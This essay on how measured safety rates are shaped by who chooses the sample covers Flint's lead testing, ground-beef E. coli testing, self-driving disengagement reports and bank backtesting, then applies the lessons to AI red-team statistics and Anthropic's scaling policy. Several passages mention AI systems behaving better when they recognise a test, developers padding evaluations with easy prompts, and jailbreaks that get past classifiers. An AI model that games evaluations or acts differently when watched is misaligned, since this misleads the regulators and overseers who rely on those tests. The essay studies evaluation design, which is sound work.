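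Some of that difference could be real, because hospitals with sicker patients have good reason to scan more. But Bilimoria and colleagues also compared hospitals by features that suggest good care, such as accreditations and participation in quality programmes. The hospitals that scored highest on these features gave the recommended preventive treatment to 95.5% of patients, compared with 93.3% at those that scored lowest. The highest-scoring hospitals also reported more clots, 6.4 per 1,000 patients compared with 4.8. Preventive treatment should not cause clots, so the most likely explanation is that the more careful hospitals also looked harder for them.

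Critics questioned whether the adjustment for patients' risk was good enough, so Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014) re-examined the problem with more detailed clinical data in *Association between Hospital Imaging Use and Venous Thromboembolism Events Rates*. A year later, in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure*, Chung, Ju and colleagues (2015) wrote that several studies had demonstrated the bias, and examined how often it causes the measure to rate a hospital incorrectly.

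The 2013 study shows that a hospital could have improved its figures by scanning less, and that patients who trusted the ranking might have avoided some of the better hospitals. It does not show that any hospital cut back on scanning for that purpose.

Dividing the clots by scans instead of patients would not have solved the problem. The hospitals that scanned least found about 16 clots per 100 scans, and those that scanned most found about 8. The hospitals that scanned most would therefore look safer, and any hospital could improve its figure by scanning patients who were unlikely to have a clot, just as adding easy prompts to a test improves an AI's result. The number of clots per patient is more like the number of incidents per million chatbot users, which looks like a failure rate but rises when the company searches its logs more thoroughly.

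The same caution applies to comparing AI companies by the incidents they disclose. A company that never searched its records as Anthropic did would have had no break-ins to disclose. Publishing how much each company searched next to its number of incidents would help, as the scan rates did for the hospitals. AI regulators could also run the same search on every system. Hospitals could do that only by scanning every surgical patient, the great majority of whom have no clot.

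## Evidence from food, water and self-driving car testing

The evidence of what American water utilities, slaughterhouses and self-driving car companies did when a test could make them look bad is better than the evidence in the hospital study, because residents, journalists and some of the companies described how the testing worked in practice.

### Lead in drinking water

Lead mostly gets into drinking water from pipes and plumbing, so the level can vary a lot from house to house. Under the federal Lead and Copper Rule of 1991, a water utility tests the tap water in some homes and must act if the *90th percentile* of the results is above 15 parts per billion (ppb). *Flint water system marks ninth year of compliance* (2025), from Michigan's environment department (EGLE), explains that a 90th percentile of 3 ppb, for example, means that 90% of the results were at or below 3 ppb. The rule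 therefore works much like a failure-rate threshold of 10%, where a home fails if its result is above 15 ppb.

The utility collects the samples itself, often by sending bottles to residents. It is supposed to choose "worst-case" homes, such as those with lead pipes, which should make the test stricter than a random sample. Exceeding the limit is not a violation, according to the City of Flint's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but it is expensive. The utility has to warn residents and treat the water to make it less corrosive, and it may have to pay to replace old lead pipes.

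Removing one or two samples can change the result. Suppose a utility tests 21 homes and the five highest readings are 8, 10, 20, 25 and 60 ppb. One common method multiplies the number of samples by 0.9, which gives 18.9, so the 90th percentile lies nine tenths of the way from the 18th reading (10) to the 19th (20). That is 19 ppb, over the limit. If the utility drops the reading of 60, it has 20 samples, and the 90th percentile is the 18th reading, 10 ppb. If it also drops the 25, the figure falls to 8.2 ppb. All three figures would be the same if the highest reading were 6,000 ppb instead of 60.

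Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to the Flint River in April 2014 to save money, and did not add the chemicals that control corrosion. The rule required 100 samples from a city of more than 100,000 people. Flint had trouble collecting that many in the first half of 2015, but newer estimates put its population just under 100,000, so officials decided that 60 would be enough. The city collected 71. The state's Department of Environmental Quality then told it to remove two, which had readings of 104 and 20 ppb.

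*Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017), a post by a statistician at the software company SAS, lists all 71 readings, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The table uses both the post's method and the one in the example above.

| Samples counted | Samples above 15 ppb | 90th percentile, SAS's method | 90th percentile, method in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 | 8 (11.3%) | 18 ppb | 17.5 ppb |
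| 70, without the 104 | 7 (10.0%) | 15.5 ppb | 13 ppb |
| 69, without the 104 and the 20 | 6 (8.7%) | 13 ppb | 11.2 ppb |

The official figure was 11 ppb. Langkjær-Bain, in *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data*, gives almost 19 ppb before the two samples were removed and 12 ppb after, presumably from another formula. All of these methods put the city over the limit with 71 samples and under it with 69, but they give different results for 70. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) calculated that the city would still have been over the limit, at 15.5 ppb, if it had dropped only one of the two. By the method that matches the official figure, dropping one would have been enough to bring the city under the limit.

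The city could also have passed by adding nine samples from homes with little lead. Then 8 of 80 samples, or exactly 10%, would have been above 15 ppb.

The state had a reason for each removal. The 104 ppb reading came from the home of LeeAnne Walters, which had a water filter, and the 20 ppb reading came from a business. But as Michigan Public points out, the rule excludes homes with filters because they might give low results, and the Walters reading was the highest of all. In February 2015, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, had also told the state by email that high lead results "still have to be included" in the calculation (Flint Water Study, 2015).

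Nobody checked the low readings as carefully, though some of them may also have come from filtered taps or businesses. Flint officials later admitted that they did not know which homes had lead pipes, and the city acknowledged in its water report for 2015 that not all of its sampling sites qualified as high-risk. Barry Nussbaum, a former chief statistician at the EPA, told Langkjær-Bain that ordinary-looking values can also be bad measurements. Rechecking only the answers that an AI grader has flagged as failures creates the same problem.

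The state denied altering the test to keep the city under the limit. The rule left it some room for interpretation. Michigan DEQ's *90th Percentile Lead & Copper Calculation*, written three years later, says the rule's unclear wording had raised many questions about how to validate samples.

The way residents collected the water probably lowered the readings as well. The city told them to run the tap for at least five minutes, then leave the water standing for at least six hours before filling the bottle. Running the tap first can flush out water that has been sitting in a lead pipe. The bottles also had narrow openings, so residents had to fill them slowly, and a slow flow is likely to dislodge less lead.

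The evidence on flushing is mixed. A study in Chicago found higher readings without flushing at most sites, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because residents had showered or washed dishes before the water stood. The difference was much larger in New York's schools. When the city flushed the taps for two hours the night before testing, 1% of the outlets were above 15 ppb. Results from a third of the schools showed nine times as many above that level when the city retested without flushing.

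Flint's problem became known because residents could test their own taps. Walters contacted the EPA and Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, whose team gave out 300 sampling kits. Residents returned 271 samples, and 45 of them (almost 17%) were above 15 ppb. Pieper, Martin and colleagues report a 90th percentile of 26.8 ppb. The residents were volunteers and may have had more reason than most to worry about their water. But the team could not target homes with lead pipes, as the official test was supposed to, so a proper official test might have found even more lead. A freedom of information request later revealed the state's instruction to remove the two samples. In October 2015, Flint went back to its old supply.

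Other cities had used similar methods. The Guardian found 33 US cities with sampling practices that might lower the amount of lead detected, and the utilities promised to change them. *Quantifying Threshold Manipulation in the Presence of Rounding* (Andarge, Ghanem and colleagues, 2025) looked for a different sign of manipulation, too many results exactly at a federal threshold. A utility at exactly 15 ppb doesn't have to act, and one at exactly 5 ppb can test less often.

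Such results can also come from innocent rounding, so the researchers developed a method to distinguish rounding from suspicious reporting and applied it to reports from 2011 to 2020. According to UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis*, about 3% of medium-sized water systems and 0.5% of small ones reported suspicious figures before 2016, when Flint's crisis led to a state of emergency. The pattern almost disappeared afterwards.

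The sudden change suggests that many of these figures were not the result of ordinary rounding, though the study doesn't allege deliberate fraud. The method would miss a utility that sampled low-risk homes or flushed the taps, because the utility's results need not fall exactly on a threshold. The true extent of the problem before 2016 may therefore have been greater than 3%.

The EPA revised the rule in 2021 and again in October 2024. The latest version lowers the limit from 15 to 10 ppb. ALL4's *Lead Copper Rule Improvements Update* notes that utilities must prioritize the sites most likely to show the highest lead levels. They must also replace their lead pipes by 2037. Smart Water Magazine's *Trump administration upholds Biden-era rule* explains that they have three years to prepare before a ten-year replacement period begins.

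The duty to replace lead pipes may improve incentives more than the lower limit does, because a utility that has to remove its pipes anyway saves less by reporting a low figure. Michigan has required utilities to replace their lead pipes since 2018.

The new rule also changes how utilities measure lead, which can greatly affect the result. In 2022, Flint's 90th percentile would have been 10 ppb based only on the first litre from each tap and 4 ppb based only on the fifth, according to Michigan EGLE's *Flint maintains compliance with lead standards during major water infrastructure upgrades* (2022). By then, the first litre gave the higher reading because the city had replaced most of its lead pipes, leaving household plumbing as the main source.

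The American Water Works Association is challenging the rule in court, mainly over the schedule and the replacement of pipes on private property. The EPA is defending the rule, with support from the environmental group NRDC (2026). EPIC's *LSL Policy Lowdown* (2026) reports that the court scheduled oral arguments for 30 September.

### E. coli in ground beef

Since 1994, the US has banned the sale of ground beef contaminated with E. coli O157:H7, a strain of bacteria that can cause kidney failure. The ban followed an outbreak at the restaurant chain Jack in the Box in which four children died. The ban is the strictest kind of count threshold, because a single positive test is enough to keep a batch off the market. But the law did not require the companies that grind the meat to test their ingredients.

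The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ran about 15,000 spot checks a year across thousands of meat plants and groceries, and acknowledged that this was not comprehensive. Otherwise, companies decided how much to test. In a USDA survey of more than 2,000 plants after an outbreak in 2007, half of the grinders did not test their finished beef for E. coli. Only 6% tested incoming ingredients at least four times a year.

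Testing beef trimmings before grinding is better for public health but worse for the slaughterhouse that supplied them. Grinders often mix trimmings from several slaughterhouses. If a grinder tests each delivery before mixing and finds E. coli, it knows which slaughterhouse sent it, and that slaughterhouse may have to recall meat it sold to other customers as well. If the grinder tests only after mixing, it loses one batch of its own beef and usually can't identify the source.

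*Trail of E. Coli Shows Flaws in Ground Beef Inspection System* (Moss, 2009), a New York Times investigation, reported that many big slaughterhouses would sell only to grinders who agreed not to test their deliveries for E. coli. Officials at two large grinding companies described these unwritten agreements. Timothy Biela, the food safety officer at American Foodservice, said the company had stopped testing trimmings ten years earlier because slaughterhouses would not sell to it otherwise. He explained, "If I test and it's positive, I put them in a regulatory situation." The company ground 365 million pounds of beef a year, so even a very large customer could find it hard to insist on testing.

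Costco, a chain of warehouse stores, began testing trimmings before grinding them after its beef made a customer ill in 1998. Its food safety director, Craig Wilson, told Moss that Tyson, one of the largest meat companies, would not supply Costco because of the testing. A Tyson spokesman would not respond to that accusation but said, "We do not and cannot" prohibit grinders from testing. CJR, a journalism magazine, called this a non-denial. Wilson's and Tyson's statements could both be true, since a company can let its customers test and still choose not to sell to those who do.

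This evidence comes from a few people at companies that bought meat, and no written contract confirms it. It does not show how common the agreements were. But Biela had little reason to invent a story that also made his own company look bad.

The investigation began with Stephanie Smith, a dance instructor left paralysed in 2007 after eating a hamburger made by Cargill. Cargill had combined ingredients from slaughterhouses in Nebraska, Texas and Uruguay and from a processor in South Dakota, and tested them only after grinding. A few months earlier, it had found E. coli in finished hamburger and could not identify the supplier responsible. It could not trace the outbreak to a particular slaughterhouse either. The outbreak made an estimated 940 people ill, and Cargill recalled about 845,000 pounds of patties.

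Cargill became much more interested in the source after victims made multimillion-dollar claims against it. A lawyer for the company searched health records nationwide and found a girl in Hawaii with the same strain. She had eaten raw beef, which he traced to the Nebraska slaughterhouse. The victims' lawyer did not think this was enough proof to sue. Testing each delivery could have identified the source for far less money, but Cargill had little to gain from knowing it when the beef was delivered.

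Some slaughterhouses also searched harder than others. Dennis Johnson, a lobbyist for the largest meat processors, told the USDA that slaughterhouses with aggressive testing programmes typically found E. coli in as much as 1% to 2% of their trimmings. Some slaughterhouses implicated in outbreaks had found none. When contamination is that rare, a slaughterhouse can easily miss it by running only a few dozen tests. Poor laboratories can also miss it. In an industry exercise with deliberately contaminated samples, some laboratories failed to detect the bacteria in as many as 80% of them.

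In a second article that December, Moss reported that the USDA had exempted a company called Beef Products from its routine testing in 2007 because it considered the company's ammonia treatment of fatty trimmings so effective. But officials who bought beef for school lunches kept testing it. From 2005 to 2009, they found salmonella in 36 of every 1,000 tests of the company's beef, compared with 9 in 1,000 for other suppliers. Beef Products replied that its testing was more likely to detect contamination. It may be right, but the rates alone don't show whether it is. The USDA withdrew the exemption after The Times presented it with the results.

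Before the first article appeared, the USDA had tried to encourage more testing. In October 2007 it recommended that processors run a few tests a year to check their suppliers' results, but it let the suppliers do the checking themselves after the industry objected. In 2008 it drafted a guideline that urged testing before grinding but did not require it. The guideline was still a draft a year later. Cargill agreed to audit its suppliers and to tell them when it found E. coli in finished beef, but not to test incoming ingredients.

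Publicity worked faster, at least for Costco. Within weeks of the first article, Tyson agreed to sell to Costco without restricting Costco's tests, according to Food Safety News' *Costco will be able to buy and test Tyson trim* (2009). A smaller grinder whose business mattered less to slaughterhouses would have had less success with such a demand. Costco later went further than regulators required with other foods, making its suppliers of bagged salad, apple slices and baby carrots test for a broader range of toxic E. coli, according to barfblog's *Why wait for government redux*.

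### Self-driving cars in California

From 2014, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report their *disengagements*, the times when a human driver took over or the car's software handed over control. Each company counted its own disengagements and reported them, along with its mileage, to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) once a year.

The DMV set no maximum rate, so this was a published measure and not a threshold. A poor figure could still hurt a company's reputation, because the reports were the only standardised information about the technology available to the US public. Claims Journal (2020) reports that Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019, Cruise 12,221 and Apple about 118. Journalists and investors compared such figures, even though the DMV said it did not intend them for comparison.

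Companies could choose where to drive. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, with its hills and cable cars, while Waymo and others also used suburbs and freeways, where humans typically have to intervene less. Freeway miles therefore lower a company's average intervention rate, just as easy prompts lower an AI system's failure rate.

In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith says that comparing companies by their disengagement rates creates "perverse incentives", since a company could register in California and never test there, or drive easy freeway miles there and do its real testing elsewhere. Arizona and Florida had become popular places to test, partly because they had no disclosure requirements. For 2019, Tesla reported a single autonomous trip of 12 miles in California, with no disengagements. There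 is no sign that Tesla was trying to improve its figures, but a perfect record over 12 miles is little evidence of safety.

Companies also had a lot of freedom to decide what to count. In its 2018 figures, Apple reported a disengagement every 1.1 miles, one of the worst rates in the state. Apple told the DMV that its approach was conservative and that it expected future reports to focus on "Important Disengagements", according to AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage for safety more frequently by design*. By that standard it had one every 2,005 miles, as MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) reports. The narrower definition made the same cars on the same roads look more than 1,700 times better. Waymo had explained in its 2016 report that drivers often took over for reasons such as a smoother ride, which it did not treat as failures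 of the technology.

Changes over time were hard to interpret too. Cruise's miles per disengagement rose from 7,635 in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* attributes this to both upgrades and new testing procedures. The cars may well have improved, but the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the new procedures.

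The companies described much of this in their own reports and then complained about the measure in public. Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, called the idea that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use "a myth", even though Cruise's figure had more than doubled in a year. He suggested that regulators look at large amounts of raw video. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, thought some of the objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, since the companies did not adequately explain their disengagements even though the rules required it.

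The most serious objection came from Chris Urmson, chief executive of Aurora and a former head of Google's self-driving team. He argued that measuring companies by disengagements creates an "odd incentive" for the person behind the wheel, who may feel pressure not to intervene. Unlike a red teamer who skips an attack and leaves a flaw undiscovered, a safety driver who hesitates may cause a crash, so counting disengagements could make the test itself more dangerous.

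At first the DMV tried to fix the measure. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), issued that April, proposed monthly reports with standard categories. Companies would have had to report a takeover even if a simulation later suggested it had been unnecessary. This would have made the figures more comparable but would not have reduced the pressure on drivers.

After public comments, the DMV dropped the reports instead. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and included precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from driving reliably. Precautionary takeovers therefore no longer make a company look worse. But the company still has to judge why the driver took over,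 and a takeover might not count if the car misjudged a cyclist while all its equipment was working.

Some of the other new measures leave less to judgement. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists them as proposed in February, including crashes, traffic violations, cars that become stuck, and hard braking. A braking event counts if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The car's sensors can record all of this. A company could still improve its figure by making its cars brake more gently, which would be dangerous if they then braked too little in an emergency.

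The state adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in. They also set a minimum amount of testing. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service, or 500,000 at each stage for heavy vehicles. It must also submit a structured argument that its vehicles are safe. The minimum prevents a company from qualifying after only 12 perfect miles, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the miles are difficult.

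### Who controls the sample

In all three cases, the people who stood to lose from a bad result could influence it without falsifying any measurements. Their methods differed between cases, as did the ways outsiders could check.

| | Lead | E. coli | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose what to test | The utility | The slaughterhouse or grinder | The car company |
| How a result could look better | Safer homes, flushed taps, removed samples | No tests before mixing | Easier roads, a narrower definition |
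| How an outsider could check | Test a tap | Buy meat and test it | Watch for crashes and violations |

Flint's residents could test their water without permission, so the official figure stood only until enough of them did. Companies that ground meat needed slaughterhouses to sell to them, so refusing to sell was an effective way for slaughterhouses to prevent tests. Outsiders could not take a company's self-driving test car onto a harder road.

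An AI system becomes easier for outsiders to test once it is released. Before release, outside testers depend on the developer for access, as grinders depended on slaughterhouses for meat. Costco could insist on testing because Tyson wanted its business. An AI tester who brings the developer no revenue has less bargaining power, unless a regulator makes the test a condition of release. Once a chatbot is public, anyone with an account can test it, much as Flint's residents tested their tap water, although the developer can still ban the account.

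## Thresholds that count missing evidence against the developer

In the lead, beef and self-driving cases, a company could look safer by collecting less evidence or easier evidence. A regulator can partly reverse this by making the developer prove that a system is safe enough, so that a gap in the evidence delays approval or leads to extra safeguards. The simplest way is to change the number the regulator compares with the limit.

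### The upper confidence bound

Suppose a developer runs 20 tests and finds no failures. The observed failure rate is 0%, but a system that fails 10% of the time would still pass all 20 tests about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the system meets a 5% limit.

The *upper confidence bound* is the highest true failure rate still reasonably compatible with the results. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. A system with a true failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, so after n clean tests the bound is the value of p that solves

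(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the bound is about 1%. After 20 it is about 15%, or 13.9% by the exact formula, so a developer who runs only 20 tests cannot meet a 5% limit even if it sees no failures. Meeting that limit takes at least 59 clean tests, because a system with a 5% failure rate has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 tests in a row (0.95^59) and a 5.1% chance of passing 58.

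A pass at 95% confidence means that a system with a true failure rate of 5% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that a system that passed is safe. If a regulator tested only systems that fail 8% of the time, a few would still pass, and all of those passes would be mistakes.

Who has the burden of proof matters a great deal in a small test. If the regulator had to prove with 95% confidence that the failure rate was above 5%, even three failures in 20 tests would not be enough to stop a release, because a system with a failure rate of exactly 5% would fail at least three times in about 7.5% of such tests. If the developer instead had to prove with the same confidence that the rate was below 5%, even zero failures in 20 tests would not be enough to allow a release.

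### What it costs a good developer

Each failure raises the number of tests a developer needs. The table shows the smallest test that keeps the upper bound below 5%.

| Failures found | Tests needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 336 | 3.0% |

A developer who finds a failure on the 59th test can continue to 93 tests and still pass if no other test fails. But this is another form of stopping early, so the early checks would need stricter limits.

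The next table applies the bound to two systems, one with a true failure rate of 3% and the other with 8%.

| Tests | Failures allowed | 3% system passes | 8% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Cannot pass | 0% | 0% |
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 4 | 28% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 94% | Under 0.01% |

A developer who thinks its system is equally likely to be either one has a 9% chance of passing with 59 tests, 14% with 200 and 47% with 1,000, so it has a strong reason to run the large test. China's standard also prevents very small tests by requiring at least 1,000 questions, but it still compares the observed rate with the limit.

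This makes it harder for a good developer to pass. With 200 tests, the 3% system passes only 28% of the time, compared with 92% when the regulator looks at the observed rate. The number of tests needed rises steeply as the true failure rate nears the limit. To have a 90% chance of passing, a developer needs about 150 tests if the true rate is 1%, about 830 if it is 3%, and about 3,700 if it is 4%. If an expert charges $50 to run and grade each test, testing costs about $7,500 at 1% and $185,000 at 4%. Some developers would find it cheaper to make the system safer than to prove that it is barely safe enough, which is a useful incentive if they know how to make it safer.

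Retries remain a problem, because a system that fails exactly 5% of the time has about an even chance of passing at least one of 14 separate trials of 59 tests each.

### How much a clean result proves

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs measures the strength of a clean result with a *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a dangerous system fails at a rate p and an acceptable one at half that rate. After n clean tests, the ratio is

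[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

This is the chance that the dangerous system would produce the clean result, divided by the chance that the acceptable one would. A ratio near 1 means the result is almost no evidence either way. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts, the ratio is 0.07 if p is 1%, so someone who initially thought the two systems equally likely should now put the chance that the system is dangerous at about 7%. If p is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to about 44%.

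Kaur calculates how many clean tests different standards of proof require. The first row of the table uses the same reasoning as the rule of three. The other rows require a clean result to be 10 or 100 times more likely with the acceptable system than with the dangerous one.

| Standard of proof | Dangerous rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system passes under 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
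| 10 times likelier | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times likelier | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A regulator that considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds, should use the last row. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed had 2,100 questions, which is enough for every standard at 1% but none at 0.1%.

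One failure in a large test can be evidence of safety. If the dangerous rate is 1%, the dangerous system should fail about 5 of 520 prompts and the acceptable one about 2.6. The acceptable system is then about seven times as likely as the dangerous one to fail exactly once, and about 14 times as likely to pass every prompt. A rule that stopped a release over any failure would block the system despite this evidence of safety. When the dangerous rate is below about 0.13%, however, one failure is stronger evidence of danger than a clean result is of safety.

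For very rare harms, a clean result stops being useful at any affordable size. If N is the largest test anyone can run and a clean result must be at least twice as likely from the acceptable system, the lowest dangerous rate the test can address is

p ≈ ln 2 / (N × ½).

With 100,000 prompts, the limit is about 1.4 in 100,000. It assumes independent prompts, a fixed way of grading, and an acceptable system that fails half as often as the dangerous one. If the regulator wanted a clean result to be ten times more likely from the acceptable system than from the dangerous one, the limit would rise to about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is rarer than the limit, because nobody has measured the rates well. But if one is, developers would need other kinds of evidence, such as limits on what the system can do.

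### Searches that can tell safe systems from unsafe ones

A good red team can provide the same evidence with much less testing. Suppose a team breaks 90% of dangerous systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. An acceptable system is then nine times as likely as a dangerous one to withstand the team (90% against 10%). If a failure rate of 0.1% counts as dangerous, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence.

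Suppose another team also breaks 90% of dangerous systems, but breaks 85% of acceptable ones too. It is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against a dangerous one. Five such failures in a row are weaker evidence than a single failure by the first team. If a team broke 90% of both kinds, its failures would be no evidence of which kind it had faced. Kaur therefore argues that attack success rate is the wrong measure of a test's quality, and that the test's ability to distinguish the two kinds of system matters more. These percentages are invented for illustration.

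Under this approach, a developer can't improve its case much by hiring a team that is bad at finding problems. If a team finds the problem in only 20% of dangerous systems and raises a false alarm on 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result is only about 1.1 times as likely from an acceptable system as from a dangerous one.

But the regulator must know how good the team is. Kaur recommends that the team demonstrate its success rate on a *positive control*, a system known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories often build such systems but almost never report the rate. The false alarm rate is harder to measure, because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Even a good positive control may overstate the test's reliability if the system under review behaves better whenever it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its evidence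 the possibility that Anthropic's models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### When the bound is misleading

The upper bound accounts for luck in drawing the sample, but not for a badly chosen sample. A developer whose system fails 0.1% of easy prompts could run 59 of them and pass 94% of the time. Mixing easy prompts with hard ones can also still help a system pass. In the earlier example of 100 hard prompts and 900 easy ones, the system's chance of passing falls from 97% to about 47% when the regulator uses the bound, but if the developer adds another 1,000 easy prompts, the system is almost certain to pass.

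Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts within a set were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This shows the sets don't represent ordinary use. They may still represent real attacks fairly well, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Prompts can also depend on each other. A tester who writes ten versions of one request learns less than from ten different requests, because a system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

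1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the developer needs about 112 clean prompts instead of 59. With 25 versions it needs about 200.

Kaur's example of a real disclosure is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. It reports failures on 4 of 328 prompts, for a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the interval estimates the share of prompts that produced a failure. A user receives one answer at a time, but nobody outside the company can calculate the failure rate per answer because Anthropic did not report how many of the answers were harmful.

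Attackers who adapt cause a different difficulty, because a bound calculated from old attacks doesn't cover new ones. In CAISI's hijacking experiment, new attacks worked about seven times as often. A red team also can't count each of its attempts as a separate test, since it learns from one attempt before making the next. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. After one unsuccessful campaign, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 95% of such campaigns would succeed. After five, the bound is still about 45%. To get it below 5%, a developer would need 59 unsuccessful campaigns that started from scratch and shared no information. Few developers could run that many, which is why the skill of each team matters so much.

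### Bank models and the tests nobody can skip

Bank regulators solved part of the sampling problem by not letting banks choose their own tests. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to absorb trading losses. A bank with an optimistic model would need less capital, so regulators compare the model's forecasts with actual results. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* sets the international standard for this comparison, called *backtesting*, and national regulators put the standard into their own rules.

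Each day the bank's model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. The bank counts its exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, and an accurate model should produce 2.5 on average. The multiplier for the bank's capital requirement is 1.50 with four or fewer exceptions, rises to 1.70 with five (a 13% increase), and then rises in steps to 2.00 with ten or more (33% above 1.50). The supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model if it has ten or more exceptions.

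Every trading day counts, so the bank cannot leave out a bad week or add quiet days. If the bank cannot calculate its profit or its forecast for a day, that day counts as an exception. An AI regulator could copy this rule by counting a lost test record as a failure. However, the supervisor may let a bank disregard an exception if the bank already holds enough capital against a risk that the model could not capture.

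The committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sets several levels of penalty because no single cut-off makes it rare both to penalise an accurate model and to pass an inaccurate one. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions. A model with three times as many exceptions as it should have still has a 12.8% chance of four or fewer, and a model with twice as many has a 43.9% chance. Results from five to nine exceptions could come from a good model or a bad one, so before acting, the supervisor should encourage the bank to supply more information.

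The Basel rules place only part of the burden of proof on the bank, giving it the benefit of the doubt up to four exceptions. A bank could not show in a year that its true exception rate was below 1%, because even 250 days without an exception give an upper bound of 1.2%, and it would need 299 such days.

The multiplier creates a new incentive to overstate risk. A bank that forecasts larger losses will have fewer exceptions, and the table of multipliers has no penalty for having too few. However, a higher estimate of risk normally means the bank needs more capital. Suppose capital is the multiplier times the estimate, and daily results follow a normal distribution. A bank that overstates its risk by 10% cuts its chance of five or more exceptions from 10.8% to about 1%, but it needs about 8% more capital on average than if its estimate had been accurate.

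Overstating risk makes more sense when an exception has other consequences. Banks must document and explain every exception, which may make risk managers cautious. A trading desk also loses the right to use the model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year, or more than 30 against a less strict forecast. A desk near the limit has the usual reason to avoid another exception. Under the same simplified assumptions, a bank that understates its risk by 10% would have more than four exceptions almost half the time and still need about 4% less capital on average, so the multiplier does not remove the incentive to understate risk.

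The version of the Basel Committee's text current in August 2026 took effect in January 2023. National rules can differ in details and dates. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required banks to count exceptions once a quarter over the preceding 250 business days.

An AI regulator could do something similar by drawing test cases from a fixed period of real use. But a bank's losses appear in its accounts whether or not anyone looks for them, while a harmful answer is counted only if somebody recognises it. Exaggerating its risk also costs a bank money every day. If an AI developer could choose its own forecast without penalty, it would forecast a high failure rate and never exceed it.

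### Safeguards unless the developer can rule out danger

A regulator or company can also decide in advance what happens when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a new model was far enough below certain capability thresholds. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to treat the model as having crossed them and apply stronger safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

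Anthropic had adopted this approach in 2024. Its earlier policy relied on tests specified in advance, which the company decided might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. If a preliminary check found that a model was not "notably more capable" than the last one to get a full assessment, the new burden of proof did not apply and Anthropic did not have to test the model further.

Anthropic applied the policy to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside red teamers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need the stronger protections, called ASL-3, but could not rule this out. It released the model with those protections while it continued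 its assessment, and said it might remove them if they proved unnecessary.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic tightened security to make the model harder for criminals to steal and added classifiers, which are separate AI models that block dangerous questions and answers. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders who reported *universal jailbreaks*, methods that reliably get past the safeguards for many different requests.

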